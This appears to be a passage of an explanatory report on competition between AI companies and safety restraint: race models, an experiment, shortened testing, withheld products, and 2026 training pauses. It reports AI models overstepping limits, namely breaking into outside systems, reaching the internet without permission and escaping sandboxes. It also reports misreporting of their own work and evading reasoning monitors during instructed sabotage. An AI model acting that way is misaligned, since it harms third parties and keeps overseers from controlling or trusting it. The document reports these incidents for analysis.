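Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because, in their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

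Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and safety research moves at half their top speed. If both slowed to the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 5% a year without any risk. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so if it also brings a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, both firms would do better by slowing down together.

That doesn't guarantee that the firms will slow down. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels, they may both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, it is no longer stable for both to race, because a firm would do better to slow down even if its rival were racing. In the slower outcome, a firm that is behind still races until it catches up. A leader that pauses therefore loses its lead, but its rival then pauses too, provided the two firms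 aren't already too far ahead of safety research.

Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The earlier finding that ignorance is safest comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose only once and so can use information about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can keep changing speed can also use that information to check that a rival is still holding back. AI companies are more like these firms, since they make new decisions all the time.

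Even so, both firms in this theory face the same risk and know how large it is, while real companies disagree about its size. The eager rivals Karnofsky describes would act as if the risk were low, so a cautious company couldn't assume they had as much reason to slow down as it did.

### What people do in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played online as rival companies. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

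But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe. They tie, and each gets 59 points, 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points. Even in the riskiest version, the chance of losing those points is only 10%, so the average result is about 99 points. A player facing a careful rival therefore has a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once, and the rival can catch up only by choosing Unsafe too.

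The researchers expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. In unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with roughly double the odds in most estimates. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

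The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. After both players chose Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe in the next round, but this effect was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

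A bigger limitation is that everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The risk also affected only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt the losing company and everyone else. The volunteers had no reputation to protect either. In an earlier version of the game, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers might find out about a company's carelessness and reject its product.

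In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same kind of race, with two to five players. Most theories predict that more competitors will mean more risk-taking, but the models showed no common pattern. A model could state the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected winnings, so these choices are poor evidence of how a company would behave.

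In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, teams act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports what the game's three senior facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. They concluded that good outcomes "almost always require coordination" between players who have strong incentives to compete. But the facilitators had to decide during play how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, so their conclusion may partly reflect what they already believed.

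### Lost money and departing staff

The desire to beat a rival makes a company less careful only when it affects particular decisions. The most obvious way it could do this is through money, but this is hard to trace. A clear case would be a company that lost customers or investors over a safety measure, then dropped the measure and gave the loss as its reason. Google comes closest, but it acted on a fear of losing money, declaring its code red before ChatGPT could have taken much of its search revenue.

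Such a fear alone can change a decision, but it leaves less evidence than a fall in sales. The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day it announced its training delay suggests that the fear can also be mistaken.

There is better evidence that staff leave to build what their company has refused to release. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google for this reason. Google still withheld LaMDA from general release for another year, so losing them doesn't seem to have changed its policy. But their departure did add a competitor, and under most of the theories an additional competitor makes a race more dangerous.

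Cautious people also leave. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with the company's leaders over its safety strategy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the resignations of Leike's colleagues as evidence that companies were giving up safety for speed. The resignations are good evidence of what those researchers believed. They may also have made OpenAI less cautious by leaving fewer people who would object to a release, but that is an inference.

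### Less time for testing

There is much stronger evidence that OpenAI gave its testers less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 had received six months of testing. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one current tester said (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

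OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

This is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. The six months spent on GPT-4 also make OpenAI's earlier caution look greater than it was, since Microsoft was already using an early version in Bing before OpenAI released the model.

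But automation doesn't address a more specific complaint about OpenAI's commitment to test specially trained versions of its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. For example, a company might train a copy of its model on extra biology material to see how much it could help a determined attacker. Such tests need custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on the newer o3-mini gave a result of this kind only for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that no standard required such training and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

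Another complaint was that OpenAI had people test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before it is finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the company might release a version its testers had never seen. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Some of the evidence comes from a named organisation describing its own work. METR says it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that, two months later, METR complained of having less time with o3 and o4-mini than with an earlier model. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR's experience doesn't establish how long OpenAI's own staff had for testing, but it makes the anonymous accounts more believable.

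OpenAI almost certainly shortened its tests, but it is less clear how much competition drove the decision. The Financial Times's sources said the company wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. They were in a position to know, but some were presumably unhappy with the company, and none of the summaries quotes a memo or an executive giving that reason. Releasing models more often leaves less time to test each one, even if a company speeds up mainly because its customers want better models. No global rule set a minimum for testing at the time, so OpenAI could shorten its tests without breaking any law.

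The same month, OpenAI added the escape clause about careless rivals to its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The clause is direct evidence that OpenAI had its rivals in mind when it revised its rules, but only timing links competition to the change on manipulation. The shorter tests and the new framework became public within a week of each other, though OpenAI could have decided on them separately.

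Companies can also lower a standard by changing what they call a product. Google's leaders approved Bard as a limited experiment after the company's reviewers had judged it not ready. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, but that may only have been because it expected little of the product.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a line

A strict safety policy can itself put pressure on the staff who apply it. Suppose a company has promised to stop training if its model becomes able to help someone build a certain weapon, and the test results are unclear. Its staff must decide which tasks to use, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and what score is high enough to count. Each choice may have several reasonable answers. If some would stop the company for years while its rivals carried on, staff will be tempted to prefer the others, perhaps without noticing.

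Karnofsky felt this pressure under Anthropic's old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls it "distortive" and writes that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little obvious benefit to the public.

Short tests add to the problem. METR expected that o3 could have scored higher on its benchmarks with more effort to draw out the model's abilities. A company that tests quickly is therefore more likely to find that its model falls below the threshold, even if everyone reports the results honestly.

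Karnofsky also describes how a demanding promise can lose its effect before anyone breaks it. People who think a requirement is unreasonable may try to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. At Anthropic, he saw staff work urgently on the ASL-3 safeguards, then lose that urgency when they turned to the next level, which seemed far out of reach. They could either try long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve security gradually and hope the stricter requirements wouldn't apply soon.

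His account deserves weight because he worked on these decisions and is admitting something awkward about his employer. But he uses it to justify a rewrite he led, and he gives no example of a judgment that the pressure changed. There is therefore good evidence of the pressure, at least at one company, but its effect on any particular model is unknown.

Karnofsky expects Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in its Risk Reports now that a bad finding doesn't automatically stop its work. That is plausible, but an honest finding may have less effect than it would have under the old policy. Some pressure against honesty also remains, because a report that a model is very dangerous could still alarm customers and regulators.

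Publishing the reasoning behind a decision can create pressure to stay cautious. After Anthropic wrote a public report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky often heard colleagues point out that if they changed a safeguard, they would have to explain why in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased the risk, without ruling them out. The pressure works only if the company expects someone to read the update and object. Outside evaluators have less to lose than the company by reporting bad news, but METR could test only the models OpenAI gave it, and only for as long as OpenAI allowed.

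## Products and models withheld while rivals released theirs

Companies have sometimes withheld a product or model for months or years while rivals offered a similar one. Usually they withheld only part of what they could have sold, and in several cases they later released the rest, sometimes as planned.

### GPT-2 and its imitators

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any piece of text. It published a version about a twelfth of the full size and withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

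Others had begun copying GPT-2 by then. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had rebuilt the full model and would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to, partly because he wanted cautious developers to be able to trust that others wouldn't undercut them. But on 22 August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

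OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nearly eleven weeks after anyone could download a close substitute, even though the substitute had removed most of the benefit of waiting. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that others had released larger models, but said it had kept to its original plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The dates support this account, since a company reacting to the substitute would probably have released its own model sooner.

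OpenAI gave up little by holding back GPT-2, because it had no products to sell in 2019 and the decision brought it a lot of publicity. Leahy's choice is a rare example of someone giving up a release out of respect for another developer's restraint, though it made little difference once Gokaslan and Cohen went ahead with their release. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which released free alternatives to GPT-3.

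### The months before GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI said it spent months on safety work first, partly because it worried that the launch might lead companies to race each other and lower their standards. It had asked forecasters how to reduce this risk, and they suggested delaying the launch by a further six months and publicising it less than GPT-3's. OpenAI doesn't seem to have waited the extra six months.

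Waiting to release GPT-4 didn't severely test OpenAI's restraint, because no competitor had released anything as capable. OpenAI also had ChatGPT, which it built on an older model and released halfway through the wait. Reuters later reported that in November officials were already considering a March launch. If so, neither ChatGPT's success nor Google's code red brought GPT-4's release forward much. But some members of the public were using GPT-4 through Bing before OpenAI released it.

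### Face recognition

In December 2018 Google said its cloud business would not sell general-purpose face recognition, which identifies people by comparing their faces with a database, until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Amazon and Microsoft were already selling such tools. Google seems to have kept to this decision, though it still used face recognition in its own consumer products and in 2019 began offering media companies a tool that recognises celebrities.

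Three other companies announced limits on their face recognition businesses within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon banned police from using its face recognition for a year, then extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said that it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it, and that it had not sold them any so far.

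IBM's example may have persuaded the others, but the protests also put pressure on all three companies, and researchers had been criticising the technology for years. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to about 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men.

Police could still buy face recognition from Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia and others. The withdrawals have mostly lasted anyway, partly because they cost the companies so little. One sheriff's office in Oregon reportedly paid Amazon only a few dollars a month. The promises were also narrow. In 2023 IBM signed a contract with the British government for a biometrics system that included face matching, and said this was consistent with its pledge because the system wasn't general-purpose. Amazon's ban covers police use of face comparison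 in criminal investigations, so it doesn't clearly rule out other government uses.

### Voice cloning

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a system that could imitate someone's voice from a 15-second recording. It had developed the system in late 2022 and was letting a few partners use it, but had not released it widely because of the risk of impersonation in an election year. Two months earlier, New Hampshire voters had received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in a primary. ElevenLabs and other companies were already selling voice cloning to the public.

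A year later OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was still testing Voice Engine with a limited set of partners. By the end of 2025 its developer documentation offered custom voices only to eligible business customers, who had to supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. OpenAI had therefore held back for well over a year after others began selling voice cloning. Meanwhile, it used the same technology for the ready-made voices in ChatGPT and sold those voices to developers, so it gave up only the part of the business that made impersonation easy.

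### Claude Mythos and its public version

Anthropic limited its preview of Mythos because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The company had given the preview to about 150 organisations since April, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that these included the US government.

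On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave the public Fable 5, in which an older model, Opus 4.8, answers questions on some risky subjects. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed, replaced the preview for a small group that defends computer systems and infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company made Fable's safeguards deliberately broad so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". It says they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but were triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions.

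The word "quickly" suggests that Anthropic felt some commercial urgency. But the company claimed that day that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities in the world. If that was true, no rival had matched those abilities when Anthropic released the public version. OpenAI first said in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that one of its models might have reached its highest danger threshold for cyberattacks.

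Anthropic kept the restrictions after OpenAI released that model in September, but has since loosened them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that November's public version, Fable 5.2, still blocks most biology research and requests to write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). In early tests, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, and business customers can use it to scan code for flaws without joining the programme for vetted security users.

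Competition from OpenAI may have encouraged these changes. But Anthropic had said in June, before OpenAI reported its new model's abilities, that it planned to reduce mistaken blocks and widen access to Mythos. The later changes follow that plan, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic gave in to competition.

Restricting Mythos also seems to have given defenders some useful time. According to Help Net Security, Mozilla used successive Claude models during 2026 to find flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers said that fewer and subtler flaws remained after each round. Criminals could no longer use any flaw that Mozilla fixed before a similar model reached the public.

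### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

The model that OpenAI warned about in August was GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the model broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

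Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, first to selected organisations and then to paying users. The standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use it for such work, and planned to extend that access to security professionals through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

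OpenAI thus withheld one set of abilities but sold the rest of its best model, despite another worrying result that might have led a more cautious company to delay the whole model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it can better control the written reasoning that OpenAI checks for signs of misbehaviour. When instructed to sabotage a task, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. But the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

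Anthropic and OpenAI restrict much the same cyber abilities, so neither loses many customers to the other by doing so. Open-weight models are more awkward competitors, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use such models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). If open models become nearly as capable as Astra, restricting Astra will mostly hinder people who obey the rules.

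So far OpenAI has responded by giving vetted users better tools. In November it offered a limited number of them GPT-6 Cyber, which it says beats Astra at most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Restricted access can also be good business. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (small pieces of text) in a month working with the company's advanced cyber models.

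### GPT-6.1 Astra and its cheaper relative

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it would not. The model was less likely than GPT-6 Astra to stay within its assigned task and less honest about what it had done. In some tests it tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe, or continued without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

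OpenAI may have caused the problem by making the model more persistent. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. A persistent model is more useful, but some of the obstacles it tries to get past are safety restrictions.

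The next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model that it said nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on professional work at a fifth of the price. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives some of OpenAI's safety results:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

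GPT-6.1 Sol was much safer than the model it replaced but did slightly worse than the flagship already on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in important ways. OpenAI may therefore have mainly considered whether each model improved on the one before it. That is a sensible minimum, but it is little help in judging whether either model was safe enough.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned an October launch, so the upgrade came between two and a half and seven weeks late. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the new version was OpenAI's most capable yet at cyber tasks and had tighter safeguards. It was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI.

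Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 about a week earlier, but nothing indicates that this determined OpenAI's release date. OpenAI had said in September that it would keep refining the underlying model, and it presumably judged that the new version met the standard GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI could withhold its best model for seven weeks while a close rival kept releasing models, though that is a short time.

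### Why some restraint lasted

Google's handling of LaMDA is the obvious contrast. In the table it appears beside the other cases:

| What the company withheld | What it could sell or offer instead | What it risked by waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | No comparable chatbot | Its search business | Google released Bard within four months of ChatGPT |
| Full GPT-2 | Smaller versions, free | Almost nothing | Full release after nine months |
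| General face recognition at Google | Tools that detect faces without naming them | A modest line of business | Apparently still withheld |
| Voice cloning | Ready-made voices | A modest line of business | Available to selected customers |
| The full cyber abilities of Mythos and Astra | Versions that refuse some requests | Some security customers | Still restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Some sales for a few weeks | A newer version after seven weeks |

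Companies held back longest when they could sell a safer version of the same technology. Such a version earns most of the money the withheld one would have, and gives most customers little reason to leave. Google had no such product in 2022, since its limited public trial of LaMDA was no substitute for ChatGPT. But the companies with a safer version also tended to be giving up a small market, and there are too few cases to tell whether the safer version or the small market mattered more.

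The threat of lawsuits probably helped keep products off the market in some cases. An Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case. A company that sells voice cloning can expect complaints from people whose voices its customers imitate. It is much harder to sue a developer because someone used its text generator to write spam, so OpenAI faced less legal risk in releasing GPT-2.

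A company's reason for withholding a product affects how it responds when rivals release theirs. If OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to keep such a tool out of the wrong hands, it had little reason to keep withholding it once a copy was available. A company that mainly doesn't want to be responsible for wrongful arrests can keep refusing to sell face recognition to the police, even if many others do. This second kind of restraint is easier to keep up, but it may protect the company's conscience or reputation more than the public.

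### The cases nobody hears about

Any list of these cases will probably miss many in which restraint lasted. If a company quietly decides not to build something, there is no launch to report and often no evidence that it had the choice. Anthropic held back its first Claude, for example, and the public learned why only when the company explained the decision the following year. When a company abandons its restraint, it usually launches a product, and journalists ask what changed. Counting the known cases would therefore make restraint seem to last less often than it does.

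But companies also have reasons to publicise caution, and some of the successes may have had more to do with business than safety. IBM gave up a product that was a small part of its sales. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos also make it harder for competitors to train models on Mythos's outputs, which Anthropic is trying to prevent. OpenAI would have had a reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra even if the model had endangered nobody, because customers won't want to give long tasks to a system that misreports what it has done.

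## The training pauses and delays of 2026

A company that halts training gives up progress as well as sales, whereas one that shelves a finished model can keep training the next. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training in the second half of 2026. Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that relies on scoring a model's outputs. The delay Anthropic announced in November affects pretraining, the long first stage.

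| Company and date of announcement | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | An attack by its agents, and signs that Astra could be dangerous | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Intrusions by its models | Riskier training environments and external cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
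| OpenAI, by 25 September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, 30 November | No particular incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI's pauses in August

In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. On 7 August OpenAI paused some work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described this as one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

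OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave both events as reasons for going more slowly. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning had already ended by then, according to *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (AFP, via ARY News, 2026). Rivals therefore couldn't have matched that pause while it lasted, unless they had heard about it privately. The largest run was still on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller ones. *Path to Astra* later reported that OpenAI lifted the hold on 28 August.

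OpenAI's restrictions went beyond training. The company had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet, then assessed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems in mid-August, and safety research had priority. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

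OpenAI was partly following its own rules. Once it thought Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards before development could continue. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because it thought a single company might be unable to keep such a promise. OpenAI's rule did delay some work on its most important model, but only for weeks, and the company itself decided when the safeguards were strong enough.

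Some of the burden continued after the pauses ended. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would add 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage of development. It says its new requirements slow releases. Over time, these permanent rules may delay OpenAI more than the two-week stop did.

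### The September pause and what rivals released

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access without permission. The company paused training of its most capable models and used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. The agents found several ways out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. According to the Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

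Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by the end of the month. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). The companies must have trained these models before OpenAI paused, so the launches aren't evidence that anyone sped up to take advantage of the pause. OpenAI also kept releasing products, launching GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, in the middle of the pause.

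OpenAI resumed training the day after Google's announcement, but it had spent the pause testing and repairing its systems, and one day is very little time to reverse such a decision in response to a rival. It is more troubling that outsiders couldn't check whether the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

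OpenAI later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It is unclear how much the pause set the company back. Just before it, OpenAI had so little computing power to spare that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company in that position could use some of the chips freed by a training pause to serve paying customers, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did. It released its most capable model yet, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than seven weeks after training resumed, so it can't have fallen very far behind.

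### Anthropic's summer halt and November delay

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In response, it halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. It announced these measures in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause covered only these environments, so much of Anthropic's other training presumably continued.

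Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. This delay was different because Anthropic chose it without a new incident prompting it. Amodei said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", WPXI reports.

During the pause, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were, but the transfers are a real sacrifice because those engineers could have been improving the next model.

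Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. If those experiments produce a better training method, Anthropic can use it in January. By then, the company will also decide for itself whether to extend the delay.

The delay also looks smaller beside Anthropic's recent speed. METR, which had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then continued at the doubled speed, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

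Anthropic could also afford to wait. Its stock-market listing had raised a record $81 billion eleven days before it announced the delay. A company that urgently needed money might have found the decision much harder. But Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its prospectus, so investors could have read about it before buying shares, and it evidently didn't deter many of them.

### What Amodei says about acting alone

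In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He wanted every frontier company to behave as if the attack had been its own failure. A company that did so would slow down after a rival's accident, when it might otherwise see a chance to get ahead.

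In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain one year, and Amodei doesn't expect the company to gain that time on its own. His plan relies on companies in democratic countries agreeing to limits, and he warns that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

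In the second part, published on 30 November, Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following the law he wants. UA.News reports that he thinks voluntary measures by individual companies are not enough and that only a law can ensure everyone complies. His Race to the Top puts little pressure on a company that attracts plenty of recruits and customers without being careful, but a law would apply to that company too.

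The law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or it could block models that pass certain thresholds without good enough safeguards. Amodei prefers thresholds. A limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies equally, whereas under a threshold a company could continue as soon as its safeguards were adequate. Companies would then have a commercial reason to work on safety quickly, but also to exaggerate how safe their models were.

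A law might not make companies careful either. thezvi agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation, but can't see how to write a risk-report requirement that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's law and another that it takes more seriously. Companies would find it harder to get by with paperwork if a regulator had the power to block a model and enough expertise to use it.

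Amodei still rejects a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country and company joined it. His answer would help show how much of Anthropic's speed is due to competition. If Amodei's only objection is that others would carry on, he should be willing to wait longer as more of them agree to stop.

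Amodei also says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. thezvi thinks the American advantage is bigger than Amodei does, and that there are other ways to slow China down.

### How rivals and governments replied

The day before Amodei's first essay appeared, Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reported that Altman had told staff that OpenAI might slow down together with its rivals, though an agreement could be hard to reach. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expressed support after the essay came out. Alberto adds that some people dismissed the essay as marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share listing, while others thought its proposals were far too weak.

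Altman soon went further than Amodei in one respect, writing that AI companies could start reassuring the public without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition rules, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But he also wrote that pacing didn't mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid.

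By the end of November, after two rounds of pauses, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on its rivals. A few hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, which companies could raise as safety improved. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI argued shared standards were essential to keep more cautious companies from being at a disadvantage.

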